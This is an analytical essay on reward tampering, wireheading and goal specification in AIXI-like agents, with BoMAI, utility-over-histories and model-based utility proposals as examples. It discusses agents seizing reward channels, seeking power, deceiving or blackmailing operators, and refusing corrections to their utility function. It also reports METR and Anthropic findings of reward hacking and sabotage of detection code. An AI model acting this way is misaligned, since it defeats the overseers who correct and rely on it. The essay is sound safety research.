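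He also considered an AIXI that has nobody to manipulate and whose reward serves its survival. It might interfere with the reward signal directly, but he thought it would probably resist doing so, much as most people avoid hard drugs because of the long-term consequences.

The comparison with drugs holds only if tampering shortens the agent's life, but Ring and Orseau's reward agent can tamper and still perceive threats.

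Hutter's later papers are more pessimistic. *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (2019), which he co-authored, asks whether sufficiently capable agents will always find ways to shortcut their reward signal. In *Asymptotically Unambitious Artificial General Intelligence* (2020), Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter wrote that AIXI would eventually seek arbitrary power so that it could intervene in its own reward, which they thought "follows straightforwardly from the directive to maximize reward". *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2025) gives the same prediction as a reason to replace the reward altogether.

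"Straightforwardly" is too strong, since under a dogmatic prior AIXI can maximise expected reward without seeking power. The prediction holds only if the agent's prior leads it to understand its surroundings and expect some benefit from controlling them, which is a reasonable assumption for an ordinary universal machine.

### A boxed agent with a short horizon

The 2020 paper by Cohen, Badri Vellambi and Hutter presents BoMAI (Boxed Myopic Artificial Intelligence), an agent meant not to seek power. Like AIXI, it receives its reward as part of its percept, but it differs in how far ahead it plans and where it runs.

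BoMAI's computer is in a sealed room with a human operator. The agent can only print text on a screen, and the operator types a reply and a reward between 0 and 1. It runs in episodes with a fixed number of steps, and it chooses actions to maximise only the current episode's reward. If the operator presses the button that opens the door, the episode ends before the door opens, and every remaining step gets a reward of 0. An operator must start the next episode.

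BoMAI could influence the outside world only through what the operator does after leaving. By then, the rewards of that episode are final, so a plan to take over a power station would earn BoMAI no extra reward even if it worked. The short horizon thus keeps the agent from seeking power outside the room, although Hutter had treated the choice of horizon as arbitrary and somewhat embarrassing.

BoMAI also explores differently from AIXI. For some whole episodes, a human mentor chooses the actions. The probability of such an episode is

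$$p = \min\{1,\; \eta \cdot \text{IG}\}$$

where IG is the information BoMAI expects to gain about the world and the mentor's way of acting, and η is a positive constant. In all other episodes, BoMAI plans with the single most probable model of the world instead of a mixture of all of them.

Cohen and colleagues prove that the expected sum of the squares of these probabilities is finite, so the mentor's share of the episodes shrinks towards zero. The sum is finite because the agent starts with a finite amount of uncertainty and so has only a finite amount to learn. They also prove that, in the limit, BoMAI collects at least as much reward per episode as the mentor would. They suspect that it would do far better, but do not prove it.

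#### The two hypotheses return

Even in the sealed room, BoMAI has to learn that outside events cannot affect its reward. Cohen and colleagues describe how it might come to believe otherwise. It might suspect that the reward that counts is the one stored in the computer's memory, not the one the operator typed. It could then try to trick the operator into starting a process outside the room that would later alter that memory cell. If nobody has ever tampered with the memory, both hypotheses fit every past reward. This is the same problem as the box and the camera, which became central in a paper two years later.

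Their answer is to change the prior. In BoMAI's models, a Turing machine has two work tapes. During an episode it can use only a short tape with ℓ cells. Between episodes it can also use an unlimited one. A model's prior weight is proportional to

$$\beta^{\ell}, \qquad 0 < \beta < 1$$

so models that need a lot of memory during an episode get less weight. With β = 1/2, thirty extra cells reduce a model's weight by a factor of about a billion.

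If outside events affect the current rewards in a model, the model has to keep track of the outside world during the episode. Otherwise, it can leave that world frozen and update it between episodes, when memory use is not penalized. Cohen and colleagues call a model benign if its rewards do not depend on outside events caused by the agent's actions in the same episode. They prove that, as β approaches 0, the probability that BoMAI eventually uses only benign models approaches 1.

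#### What the proof assumes

The theorems require the true environment and the mentor's true policy to be among the candidates BoMAI considers, so no real computer could run BoMAI. The safety theorem also assumes that nobody has tampered with the computer and that no information can leave the room while the door is closed.

The safety theorem relies most heavily on the paper's Space Requirements Assumption, which states that any sufficiently accurate model that is not benign uses more memory than the true one. Cohen and colleagues offer some evidence for it from a public leaderboard of learning programs, where the memory use of the better-than-median programs increased with the size of their environments. They present this only to show that the assumption can be tested. It is weak support, since the dangerous model may need only one additional fact about a memory cell, not a detailed simulation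 of the world.

The word "asymptotically" in the title is also a significant restriction, because the theorem doesn't establish when BoMAI becomes safe. Cohen and colleagues argue informally that the agent would learn early on that opening the door ends its reward, well before it knew enough about the outside world to make elaborate plans. A harsher memory penalty might also delay learning, because it gives more weight to models that are too small to be true, which the agent needs data to reject.

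Inside the room, BoMAI earns reward for answers that convince the operator, whether or not they are correct, so it has no reason to avoid deceiving the operator. Cohen and colleagues do not consider this deception dangerous, because people can discover a faulty answer later and adjust the procedure. They suggest, for example, asking BoMAI in a new episode for the best argument against its own proposal, so that the operators become better judges.

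They take blackmail more seriously. BoMAI might threaten to damage the outside world unless the operator gives it full reward, and it would have no reason to withdraw the threat because it is indifferent to what happens there. They reply that BoMAI can act outside only through the operator, who can prevent the damage by doing nothing after he leaves. This works only if the operator stays calm and can tell which of his actions would carry out the threat.

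The design also limits what the agent can do. To apply it to the cleaning robot, the owner would have to lock herself in the flat and give all her rewards before she opened the door. Dust that damages a child's lungs years later could not lower the robot's reward, because the episode would already have ended. A short horizon also would not stop the robot from turning the dial of a spare remote within the same hour, since it has a brush as well as a screen. BoMAI is better suited to answering questions whose answers a person can judge immediately.

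### Systems trained with reward

AIXI is defined to maximise reward. Alex Turner argues in *Reward Is Not the Optimization Target* (2022) that a neural network trained with reward need not have reward as its goal. In his account, reward determines how the training procedure changes the network. It strengthens whatever computations led to the rewarded behaviour, and these need not include any thought of reward.

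In the interview, Fin illustrates the idea with a litter of ten dogs. A breeder picks the dog that performs best at a task, breeds from it, and repeats this for generations. The resulting dogs are good at the task, but none of them has learned that there was a selection process.

A network that controls a cleaning robot might likewise develop a strong tendency to approach dirt and run the brush. If the robot never touched the spare remote during training, no reward strengthened the habit of touching it. The network might even understand that turning the dial would produce a high number and still have no inclination to turn it. AIXI would turn the dial if it expected that to bring more reward than any other action, because it is defined to take the action with the highest expected reward.

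Another difference is that AIXI gets a reward in every percept for as long as it runs. Cohen points out that people who use ChatGPT cannot enter rewards as they go, because the developers' ratings are part of its training. A network that no longer receives a reward has no reward channel to seize, although it may still try to influence whatever it treats as a sign of success.

Cohen has two replies to Turner. First, he returns to the series of unfamiliar games, where the agent has to learn each new goal from what it observes. Cohen argues that such an agent must treat some observation, such as the score on the screen, as evidence of what it should be doing, and that it can interfere with that observation, whether or not anyone calls it "reward". Second, he doubts that a system could obtain far more reward than any person could unless it was trying to get reward. When someone says that a chess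 program "just wants to win at chess", Cohen would say that it believes reward comes from winning, and he thinks the two descriptions mean the same thing.

His point about games is a good argument against the idea that advanced systems could manage on habits alone. But treating a score as evidence is different from treating it as the goal. A robot could use the owner's dial to learn what she wants and disregard any reading it had produced itself, just as a student can learn from marks without wanting to forge them. Its behaviour would differ from a reward maximiser's only once it found the spare remote. Cohen's two descriptions of the chess program also differ at that point, because a program that wants to win would refuse a false report of victory, while one that wants reward would accept it.

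Even if Turner's objection is right, a trained system might still seize control of its reward. His post quotes Quintin Pope's remark that an AI would probably want to control its reward button, to stop others from using it to change the AI's values. An agent with no interest in reward itself would have this reason to seize the button.

#### Evidence from trained models

Experiments on language models support parts of both positions. METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, reported in *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025) that OpenAI's model o3 sometimes exploited a task's scoring instead of doing the task. It did so in 8 of 1,087 runs (0.7 per cent) on a broad set of software tasks and in 39 of 128 runs (about 30 per cent) on a set of AI research tasks. METR suggests the rates differed because the model could see the whole scoring function in the research tasks. When METR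 asked o3 ten times whether such a strategy matched the user's intentions, it said no every time.

The difference between the two sets fits Cohen's argument, since the exploits were common where the model could easily distinguish the scorer from the task. But METR was testing o3, not training it, so a high score brought no reward. The model may have had the score as its goal, or it may have carried over a habit that earlier training had strengthened. The counts alone are not enough to tell which explanation is right.

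*Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (2025), by Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic, gives more evidence about what reward does to a network. They told a model about ways to exploit scoring, then trained it with reward on real coding tasks where such exploits worked. The model learned to use them and also began to misbehave in ways that the training had never rewarded. In one test, it tried 12 per cent of the time to sabotage research code meant to detect such exploits.

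In another version, the training instructions told the model that exploiting the scoring was acceptable. The model still exploited it in more than 99 per cent of cases, but the other misbehaviour fell by 75 to 90 per cent. The two models had learned to collect reward in the same way but acted very differently elsewhere, which is hard to explain if reward simply becomes a network's goal. Such an instruction would change AIXI's behaviour only if it changed the rewards AIXI expected. The result favours Turner's account of how training works but gives little reassurance about safety, because the sabotage occurred without any reward for it.

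## Can the reward be replaced by a utility function over histories?

Formally, one can delete the reward from AIXI's percepts and have the agent maximise the expected value of a utility function over its whole history. This removes the signal that a reward maximiser would try to control. But a history contains only the agent's actions and percepts, so the goal still isn't defined over the state of the environment.

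### Scoring everything the agent saw and did

Daniel Dewey proposed this change in *Learning What to Value* (2011) and called the result an observation-utility maximiser. He argues that the goal of collecting reward does not match human goals, so reinforcement learning agents will often act in ways that conflict with what people want. He also objects that a reward maximiser ignores everything in its history except reward. Suppose the robot collects 40 units of reward in one possible future because it cleans, and 40 in another because the cat falls asleep on the remote control. AIXI ranks the two futures equally, even though the camera pictures differ.

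Dewey's agent can use the pictures. A function U of the complete history takes the place of the sum of rewards in AIXI's formula:

$$a_k = \arg\max_{a_k} \sum_{e_k} \cdots \max_{a_m} \sum_{e_m} \,U(a_1 e_1 \ldots a_m e_m) \sum_{q\,:\,U\!M(q,\,a_1 \ldots a_m)\,=\,e_1 \ldots e_m} 2^{-\ell(q)}$$

Here UM is the universal machine, written as U in earlier formulas. The programs, their weights and the tree of maxima and averages are unchanged. The robot's percept is now only the camera picture. The robot's owner might define the utility function U as the number of cycles in which the picture shows a clean floor, minus ten for each picture of a broken vase.

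AIXI's reward comes from the environment, so AIXI has to predict what its owner will send, and it gains if it can influence what she sends. Dewey's agent has U as part of its definition, so no program in the mixture can change what a given history is worth. The formal change is small, and one could even describe Dewey's agent as a reward maximiser with a reward of U in the last cycle and 0 before it.

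### Every agent fits the form

Dewey also proved that any agent can be written as an observation-utility maximiser. Take an agent A that outputs a definite action after every history. Let U be 1 if every action in a history is the one A would have taken at that point, and 0 otherwise. An agent is certain to score 1, the maximum, if it copies A, and 0 if it deviates even once. The maximiser of U therefore acts exactly as A does, whatever it believes about its environment.

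If A is a robot that spins on the spot, U is 1 for histories that consist of spinning. One can even choose AIXI as A. The resulting agent has no reward in its formula's bracket, but it seizes the owner's remote whenever AIXI would, because U gives full marks for doing what AIXI does. (The percepts would have to keep their reward component, since AIXI's choices depend on it.)

The proof makes the framework completely general, so someone who knows only that a robot maximises a utility function over histories cannot infer that it will protect itself, seek power or leave its camera alone. Dewey could argue that reward maximisers typically try to control whoever rewards them, but a class that contains every agent can have no such typical behaviour.

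U is a poor explanation of the robot's behaviour, because evaluating U requires running A, so A has already chosen the action before the maximiser labels it with a 1. The proof still holds, because the definition of the class puts no limit on what U may contain. Anyone who wants predictions has to restrict U, for example to functions that are short to write down or that depend only on percepts. Ring and Orseau could predict that their goal-seeking agent would use the delusion box because they had made its utility depend only on percepts.

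Leike and Hutter got a similar result while keeping reward as the goal. They chose a belief, the dogmatic prior, that made spinning optimal, whereas Dewey chooses the goal and allows any belief.

The construction doesn't help an owner get a robot that cleans well, because to use it she would first need a program that cleans well.

### Could the agent rewrite its own score?

A real machine has to compute U somewhere. Heinisch's 2012 proposal also replaced AIXI's reward with a utility function, and one commenter concluded that the change makes no difference. The commenter argued that the machine still selects behaviour that maximises an internal measure, whether it is called a reward or a utility, so a clever enough machine would alter the measure.

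Suppose the robot keeps its count of clean pictures in a memory cell and could overwrite the cell with a billion. It predicts that it would then sit idle and receive a hundred pictures of a dirty floor. It applies its current U to that predicted history and gets 0, because the history contains no clean pictures. The number in the cell does not enter the calculation, so the robot has no reason to overwrite it.

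The commenter would be right about a machine that predicts the future content of the cell and chooses actions to raise it. The formula describes a different machine, but the two could behave alike for years, and a builder who wanted the one in the formula would have to make sure she had not built the other.

#### When the function changes

Someone might also change the function later. Heinisch mentions programmers who correct a mistake, as well as accidents and deliberate tampering. She imagines a screen that may show the agent a different utility function in each cycle, and compares three ways of planning for this:

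- Agent 1 uses the function on the screen now and acts as if it will never change.
- Agent 2 scores each cycle with the function that will be on the screen in that cycle.
- Agent 3 scores everything with the function that will be on the screen at the end.

A commenter tested Agent 1 with a two-move game. For the cleaning robot, move A could mean working on the kitchen and move B staying on the charger. Cleaning the kitchen takes two cycles, and stopping halfway leaves the furniture in the hall. Between the moves, a program predictably replaces the robot's utility function with another.

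| Moves | Score before the swap | Score after the swap |
|---|---|---|
| A, A | 10 | −1 |
| A, B | −1 | 10 |
| B, A | 0 | 0 |
| B, B | 1 | 1 |

Agent 1 starts on the kitchen because it expects to finish and score 10. After the swap it prefers to stop halfway, which is the worst result under its original function. A robot that foresaw the swap would stay on the charger, because it would then choose B again and score 1 under either function. Heinisch replied that she assumed Agent 1 could not foresee its own later choices, because AIXI's model of the world does not include the agent.

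She preferred Agent 2 and invited readers to find its flaws. Orseau and Ring's Simpleton Gambit exposes one. In it, an agent can get maximum utility for ever by agreeing to become a simpleton that always takes the same action. Suppose the robot has 100 cycles left after the present one and scores 0.9 in each by cleaning. If it accepts, it will spin on the spot, and its new function will give it 1 per cycle. Agent 2 gains 0.1 in each of 100 cycles, so it accepts unless its present function subtracts at least 10 for accepting. Agent 3 always accepts, since only the last function counts. Heinisch agreed in the comments that Agent 2 would probably accept too, depending on how long it had left and how heavily its current function penalised the change.

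Another commenter suggested a fourth rule, in which the agent predicts what its later functions will make it do but scores the results with its current function. Spinning earns 0 under the current function and cleaning earns 90, so the robot refuses. Heinisch wrote that she liked the idea. The rule meets both conditions Everitt and colleagues give for harmless self-modification.

The robot applies the same rule when the change would be an improvement. If the owner notices that she gave it the wrong function and wants to install a better one, the robot compares 90 with the score its behaviour under the better function would get from the old one, and it will usually keep the old one. A reward maximiser, by contrast, would accept a change in what its owner rewards, as long as the rewards stay as high.

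### Scores without a ceiling

AIXI's reward has an upper limit because it is part of a percept and there are only finitely many percepts. A utility function over histories may have no upper limit, for example if the owner thinks twice as many clean days are always twice as good. De Blanc proved in *Convergence of Expected Utility For Universal AI* (2009) that, under certain assumptions, the expected utility of every policy is then undefined, so it can't be used to choose actions.

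His theorem has two main assumptions. The first is that the agent gives every computable environment a probability above zero, and that a program can calculate a lower bound for each of these probabilities. The second is that the utility function is unbounded in a way that a program can verify, so that for any number, some finite series of percepts guarantees a utility above it. Under these assumptions, the expected utility of every policy is either infinite or undefined.

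This is because short programs can describe enormous numbers. Suppose U is the number of clean pictures in the robot's life, and consider environments that show a clean floor for N cycles, whatever the robot does, and a dirty one from then on. If the program writes N as a power, each extra digit in the exponent makes the program three or four bits longer. The program lengths below are invented, but they grow at that rate.

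| Clean pictures N | Program length | Weight × N |
|---|---|---|
| 2<sup>10</sup> | 30 bits | 2<sup>−20</sup> |
| 2<sup>100</sup> | 34 bits | 2<sup>66</sup> |
| 2<sup>1000</sup> | 37 bits | 2<sup>963</sup> |

The last column shows what each environment adds to the expected utility, and it grows without bound even if one ignores the programs in which the clean pictures never stop. The general proof uses environments whose utility grows faster than any computable function. Their probabilities have a computable lower bound, so they cannot shrink fast enough to compensate. Infinitely many environments therefore contribute at least 1 each, and the sum of these contributions has no finite value.

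These environments remain possible whether the robot brushes the kitchen or spins in the hallway, so both policies have infinite expected utility and the formula cannot rank them. If the utility is also unbounded below, the sum contains both infinite gains and infinite losses, so it is undefined.

More evidence doesn't help, because de Blanc constructs his environments to match everything the agent has already experienced and to yield high utility only afterwards. Infinitely many of these environments remain possible however much the agent has observed.

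There are two simple ways to keep expected utility from being infinitely large. The first is to give the agent a finite lifetime. With finitely many actions, percepts and cycles, there are only finitely many histories, so their utilities have a maximum. Heinisch points out that expected utility is then always finite, even for a function that would be unbounded over an endless life. The second is to put an upper bound on U. If no history can have a utility above 1, the expected utility cannot exceed 1 either.

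Heinisch also considers the more ambitious answer of letting utilities take values in a number system that includes infinite and infinitesimal numbers. She had met someone who said his ideal utility function gave infinite negative utility to every moment he was not alive. Such a system can rank one infinite good above another, but it doesn't give de Blanc's sum a value, because the sum keeps growing by steps of at least 1, and such a series doesn't converge in any ordered number system with the usual addition and division.

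### Which functions have a best policy?

Even when utility has an upper bound, an agent that lives forever may have no optimal policy. In *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, Cole Wyeth and Marcus Hutter define a version of AIXI for any continuous utility function and prove that an optimal policy always exists. They believe this is the first rigorous definition for a general class of utility functions. It covers Orseau's knowledge-seeking agents and also assigns utilities to histories that end early.

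A utility function is continuous if a long enough initial part of a history determines its utility to any desired precision. Discounted reward is an example. If rewards lie between 0 and 1 and the discount factor γ is 0.9, everything after the first 44 cycles changes the total by less than one per cent of its maximum.

Wyeth and Hutter give an example in which no policy is optimal. An agent can either wait or act. The first time it acts, at step t, it receives a reward of 1 − 1/t, and it receives nothing at any other time. Rewards are not discounted, so the agent always does better by acting one step later, but if it waits forever it receives nothing.

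| Step at which the robot uses the polish | Score |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.5 |
| 10 | 0.9 |
| 100 | 0.99 |
| Never | 0 |

Waiting from step t to step t + 1 adds 1/(t(t + 1)) to the robot's score. The gain is 0.009 at step 10 and about 0.0001 at step 100, but it is never zero. Whatever step the robot chooses, the next would have been better, so there is no best policy. A robot that keeps taking the better option waits forever and scores 0, like Hutter's immortal worker who never starts the holiday.

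The function is discontinuous at one history, the one in which the robot waits for ever. That history has a score of 0, but after any finite number of waiting steps the robot could still reach a score close to 1, so no finite part of the history determines the score. Unbounded utility is not the cause, because every score here lies between 0 and 1.

The existence proof depends on continuity. If a utility function is continuous, the distant future hardly affects the score, so the agent faces something close to a finite problem, and finite problems have best plans. Looking further and further ahead, one can choose a series of near-best plans that approaches a limit, and continuity ensures that the limit is as good as the plans approaching it. This fails in the polish example, where the plans "act at step 10", "act at step 100" and "act at step 1,000" get better and better, but their limit is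 "never act", the worst plan of all.

Discounting fixes the problem in this example. If the robot multiplies a payment at step t by 0.9<sup>t</sup>, the best time to use the polish is step 4, for a score of about 0.49.

Alex Mennen had given nearly the same example, with the same condition as a remedy, in *A utility-maximizing varient of AIXI*, a LessWrong post of December 2012. He also offered a way to do without continuity when the utility has an upper bound. At the start, the agent picks a policy whose value is within a small tolerance of the best possible value, and follows it forever. With a tolerance of 0.01, the robot could commit to step 101. The commitment has to be binding, because a robot that reconsidered at step 101 would find step 102 better.

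Continuity also solves de Blanc's problem in this setting. Since the agent has finitely many actions and percepts, there is some length at which every possible beginning of a history determines the score to within 1. There are only finitely many beginnings of that length, so the scores are bounded.

The condition excludes some goals that an owner might well have. Suppose she wants U to be 1 if the robot never breaks the vase and 0 if it ever does. No finite beginning of an unbroken history determines U, since the robot could still break the vase later. She could make the function continuous by discounting later breakage, but with γ = 0.99 a vase broken at step 1,000 counts only about 0.00004 times as much as one broken now. The theorem does not guarantee a best policy for her original function, though one may exist, because continuity is sufficient but not necessary.

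### What a better function could prevent

The theorem holds regardless of which histories the function assigns high utility. A best policy exists for a continuous function that counts pictures of dirt, just as it does for one that counts pictures of clean floors. Wyeth writes in *AIXI with general utility functions*, his note on the paper, that he doesn't imagine it is easy to write down a safe but useful function, and that the paper does not address this problem directly.

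An advantage of U over reward is that it can take the agent's actions into account. If the designer knows that an action reprograms the delusion box, she can subtract 1,000 points from every history that contains that action. The robot cannot erase the action from its history, and no false picture makes up for the penalty. AIXI could not have such a penalty, because the owner would have to send it through the channel that the box controls.

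Mennen accepts that such penalties help but objects that the agent would exploit any flaw in them. Suppose the robot has 100 cycles left, and U counts clean pictures. The robot needs ten cycles to clean the kitchen but only two to reach a poster of a spotless floor in the hallway.

| Plan | Clean pictures | Score with the penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Reprogram the box | 99 | −901 |
| Park in front of the poster | 98 | 98 |
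| Clean the kitchen | 90 | 90 |

The penalty makes the robot drive to the poster instead of using the box. It gets there by ordinary driving, which the designer can't simply forbid, and she may not have thought of posters when she wrote the function.

A flaw in the utility function matters only if exploiting it yields more utility than doing the intended task. If the poster were fifteen cycles away, the robot would clean the kitchen, even though the function would still have the same flaw. Mennen's conclusion that the incentive against tampering would have to be perfect is therefore slightly too strong. But an agent that searches all possible plans is likely to find an easy exploit if one exists, and the designer has to anticipate it.

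Because a history includes actions, a utility function over histories can also distinguish between the robot's two brushes, which lead to the same pictures although only the stiff one removes the dust. A designer who knows this can give extra points for using the stiff brush. The robot will then use it, but only because she knew which brush worked. If the supplier later swaps the bristles, and the robot works out from the packaging that the soft brush now removes the dust, it will still use the stiff one for the points.

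She cannot do this with the two bedroom programs, which differ only in whether the dust is still there. The robot's actions and pictures are identical in both, so U must give both the same score. De Blanc calls defining utility over perceptions perhaps the most philosophically questionable assumption in his paper. He compares it to assuming that a person cares about perceiving family and friends, and not about the family and friends themselves.

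## Can the goal be defined over the world the agent infers?

The goal can formally be defined over the world the agent infers. The agent scores the world each of its programs describes and averages the scores, weighted by how probable it considers each program. Such an agent gains nothing from percepts it knows it has faked, because they don't change its estimate of the world. But someone has to supply a rule for finding "floor" and "dirt" inside programs that represent the world in very different ways, and none of the main proposals includes one that works for arbitrary programs.

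### Scoring the program

Mennen's 2012 variant of AIXI makes this change in one step. In AIXI's formula, the rewards stand outside the sum over programs. All the programs in that sum produce the same percepts, and therefore the same rewards, so one can move the rewards inside the sum without changing any value. There, a function that examines the program itself can take their place:

$$a_k = \arg\max_{a_k} \sum_{e_k} \cdots \max_{a_m} \sum_{e_m} \;\sum_{q\,:\,U\!M(q,\,a_1 \ldots a_m)\,=\,e_1 \ldots e_m} U(q,\,a_1 \ldots a_m)\; 2^{-\ell(q)}$$

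A program and a list of actions together determine everything that happens in the simulated world, including events that never show up in a percept. U can run the program and count the dust under the simulated bed. The two bedroom programs, which any goal over percepts must score the same, now get different scores.

Mennen assumes that U is bounded, and adds the continuity condition for an agent that lives forever. He concludes that there is no danger of wireheading. He also concludes that U only has to compute everything that happens in a program and decide how desirable it is, but those two tasks are most of the difficulty.

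### The average is a function of the history

The agent never finds out for certain which program is true. What it can calculate after a complete history h is the average score of the programs that still fit:

$$\bar U(h) = \sum_{q\ \text{fits}\ h} w(q \mid h)\; U(q,\,a_1 \ldots a_m)$$

Here w(q | h) is the posterior weight of q. Multiplying Ū(h) by the total weight of the programs that fit h gives the inner sum in Mennen's formula. An agent that maximises Ū as an ordinary utility function over histories therefore makes the same choices as Mennen's agent, which makes a goal over the inferred world a special case of a goal over histories.

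In the bedroom example, Ū is 8/9 if the robot only brushes and 1 if it also mops. The function still gives each history a single score, whichever program is true, but that score now depends on what the robot believes about the dust.

This is better than awarding points for particular actions. A robot that gets extra points for using the stiff brush keeps using it after the supplier has swapped the bristles. Suppose the packaging makes the robot 95 per cent confident that the soft brush now removes the dust and the stiff one grinds it. Under Ū, using the soft brush is then worth 0.95 and using the stiff one 0.05, and nobody has to rewrite the function.

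The cost is that Ū contains the agent's beliefs, including those that rest only on arbitrary program lengths.

### What a faked picture is worth

Suppose the cat has left dirt in either the kitchen or the bathroom, with equal probability, and the robot has two cycles left. It can look through the kitchen door and then brush the dirty room, or it can spend the first cycle setting its delusion box to show clean floors from then on.

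| Plan | Expected number of clean pictures | Probability that both rooms end up clean |
|---|---|---|
| Look into the kitchen, then brush the dirty room | 1.5 | 1 |
| Set the box, then brush one of the rooms | 2 | 0.5 |
| Set the box, then stay on the charger | 2 | 0 |

A robot that counts clean pictures uses the box to fake them, but a robot that scores the state of the flat it infers does not. The programs "dirt in the kitchen" and "dirt in the bathroom" both predict the faked picture with certainty, so seeing it leaves their weights equal. If the second robot used the box, it would lose the information it needs to pick the right room to clean.

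The same holds for any fixed U over programs, as long as the agent updates its beliefs by Bayes' rule. The agent's current estimate equals the probability-weighted average of the estimates it may have later, so it cannot expect to become more confident that the floor is clean just by choosing what to look at. A plan is therefore worth more only if it leads to a cleaner floor in the worlds the agent believes in.

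This removes a motive for self-deception but does not make the agent hard to deceive. If the owner's son tapes a photograph of a clean kitchen over the lens, and the robot gives that possibility little weight, it will believe the kitchen is clean.

### Hibbard's model-based utility functions

Bill Hibbard reached a similar design from a more practical direction. His *Model-based Utility Functions* (2012) starts with the example of his dogs, which are out of sight as he writes. He believes they are resting in the kitchen, and he cares about their well-being, so he has a reason to avoid any delusion that would stop him from knowing how they are.

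His agent calculates utility in two steps. It first picks the single program that best explains the history, allowing for how simple the program is:

$$q_0 = \arg\max_{q}\; P(h \mid q)\,\rho(q)$$

Unlike AIXI's programs, these can contain chance, so one program can describe a noisy world. The same history may then fit many sequences z of the program's internal states, such as which tiles were dirty in each cycle. The agent scores each sequence and averages:

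$$u(h) = \sum_{z} P(z \mid h, q_0)\; u_{q_0}(h, z)$$

The resulting utility, u, is again a function of the history. Hibbard notes that the history has to include the agent's actions, because an agent that ignored them could not take into account that it had blinded itself. A computer can calculate u, possibly by approximation, if the models are of certain standard finite kinds and the search for the goal inside them always halts.

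The agent cannot use this function from the start, because it doesn't yet have a model. Until some step M, it follows a training function that rewards learning about the environment, and then it switches to the real goal.

#### Two small examples

In one of Hibbard's examples, a switch keeps its position for four steps and then takes a random one. The agent scores 1 whenever its previous action matches the switch. It can observe the switch, but it can also overwrite its own observations, which acts as a simple delusion box. An agent that leaves its observations unaltered is right in three steps out of four and half the time in the fourth, so it averages 0.875. An agent that keeps overwriting them can't tell where the switch is and averages 0.5.

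The agent can learn that the switch and the reading are different things. If it overwrites the reading for a step or two and then stops, the old value returns, so something other than the reading must have stored that value. The goal refers to whatever stored it.

In his other example, the environment has three yes-or-no variables. The agent sees only two of them, and its goal concerns the third. The visible pair runs through a cycle of seven steps. Two such variables have only four combinations, which are too few to distinguish seven steps, so the agent infers a third variable. At each step, there is a 1 per cent chance that one variable takes the opposite of its expected value. An agent that blinds itself therefore becomes less and less sure of the hidden variable's value.

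The argument depends on that 1 per cent. Hibbard acknowledges that in a fully deterministic world, an agent with an accurate model has no further need to observe. It would still have no reason to fake its percepts, but it would lose nothing by doing so, and a small side benefit could be enough to make it fake them.

He also acknowledges that he has examples but no general proof. In both examples, the agent's actions have no effect on the environment's variables. The examples show that such an agent prefers to observe its environment accurately, but not what it would do to a world it can change, which is what an owner might worry about.

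#### What the designer has to know

Hibbard distinguishes three situations. If the designer knows the environment completely, as in chess, she can write the goal directly into the model. If she knows something about it, she can write specifications, such as a person's name, description and photograph, that the agent later matches to parts of its model. If she knows nothing, a model-based goal is impossible. He adds that using reward doesn't really solve the last case, because knowing that a signal accurately indicates what the agent should do is already significant knowledge about the environment.

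The physical world belongs to the second case. A specification may match nothing in the learned model, in which case the agent fails or keeps searching, or it may match the wrong thing. In 2001 Hibbard proposed training a system to recognise happy people and building a more intelligent one to produce whatever the first recognised. Soares (2015) objects in *The Value Learning Problem* that such a machine would mass-produce cheap mechanical dolls that set off the recogniser, and notes that Hibbard has since acknowledged the flaw. The dolls are real objects, so the machine would have no false beliefs about them. Defining the goal over the world removes the agent's reason to deceive its own senses, but the agent can still satisfy a bad description of the goal.

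Choosing one program, as Hibbard does, also brings back a risk that averaging avoids. Suppose the robot gives a weight of 0.6 to "the bedroom is dusty" and 0.4 to "the bedroom is clean". The program with the most weight gives a score of 0. Now let the robot run an unreliable test that will move the weight of "clean" to either 0.51 or 0.29, with equal probability. Half the time, "clean" will have the most weight and the score will rise to 1. If the robot keeps revising which program it scores by and foresees this, it expects the test to raise its score by 0.5, although the test removes no dust. If it averages over both programs instead, its expected score stays at 0.4.

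Hibbard proves that his agent will not rewrite its own utility function if its discount factor is constant, the environment cannot read or alter its program, and it changes itself only for a strict gain. The proof isn't specific to model-based goals, and it is consistent with the conditions for harmless self-modification that Everitt and colleagues found.

### Programs that share no vocabulary

AIXI considers every program, and programs can store a dirty floor in any way at all. Suppose the owner of the cleaning robot looks at a floor-plan program, finds the list of marked tiles and defines U as minus the number of marks. The same rule gives odd results elsewhere:

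| Program | How it represents dirt | What the rule finds |
|---|---|---|
| Floor plan | A mark on each dirty tile | The right number |
| Floor plan with opposite marks | A mark on each clean tile | The number of clean tiles |
| Simulation of particles | The positions of billions of grains | No marks, so a spotless flat |

The owner can inspect three programs, but the mixture contains infinitely many, and the ones that predict best may be the hardest to read.

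Soares gives the example of a machine with the simple goal of producing diamond. Its programmers use an atomic model of physics and label outcomes by the number of carbon atoms bonded to four other carbon atoms. The machine then develops a nuclear model, which contains protons, neutrons and electrons but has no separate entry for atoms. Nothing in the new model matches the programmers' definition of carbon, so every outcome under that model scores the same. The machine's choices then depend on the small remaining probability that the old model is true.

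The robot would behave the same way. Suppose it gives the particle simulation a weight of 0.999 and the floor plan 0.001. Every plan scores 0 under the simulation, so the robot acts entirely on the floor plan, a model it considers almost certainly false. If that model predicts that water removes dirt and the simulation predicts that water ruins the floorboards, the robot will use water.

More computing power would not help. The Alignment Forum's article *ontology identification* poses the problem for an imagined diamond-maker with unlimited computing power, a processor outside the world and no rivals. According to the article, writing a function that identifies the amount of diamond would probably be difficult even if we could define diamond exactly.

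These difficulties make Hutter's choice look more reasonable. Every program in AIXI's mixture outputs percepts in the same alphabet, so percepts are the one vocabulary that all the programs share. De Blanc makes this point about AIXI in *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems* (2011), but is still dissatisfied with the result, because an agent's builders care about its effects on the world and any reward is only a proxy for them. In a companion report, *Formalizing Two Problems of Realistic World-Models* (2015), Soares likewise argues that Hutter solved the problem of maximising sensory rewards, which is a different problem from achieving goals in the world.

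### Carrying a goal from one model to another

De Blanc proposes that the programmer write the goal for one model she understands and that a procedure translate it to the others. If U scores the states of the old model and φ maps each state of the new model to a state of the old one, then U(φ(s)) scores the new state s. The map may be uncertain, giving a probability distribution over several old states for one new state.

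To find φ, he looks for a pair of maps, one in each direction, that make the two models behave as similarly as possible. Predicting the effect of an action in the new model should give nearly the same result as translating the state into the old model, predicting the effect there and translating back. The observations should also agree. He measures the disagreement with the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard way to quantify how far one probability distribution is from another, and searches for the maps with the smallest total.

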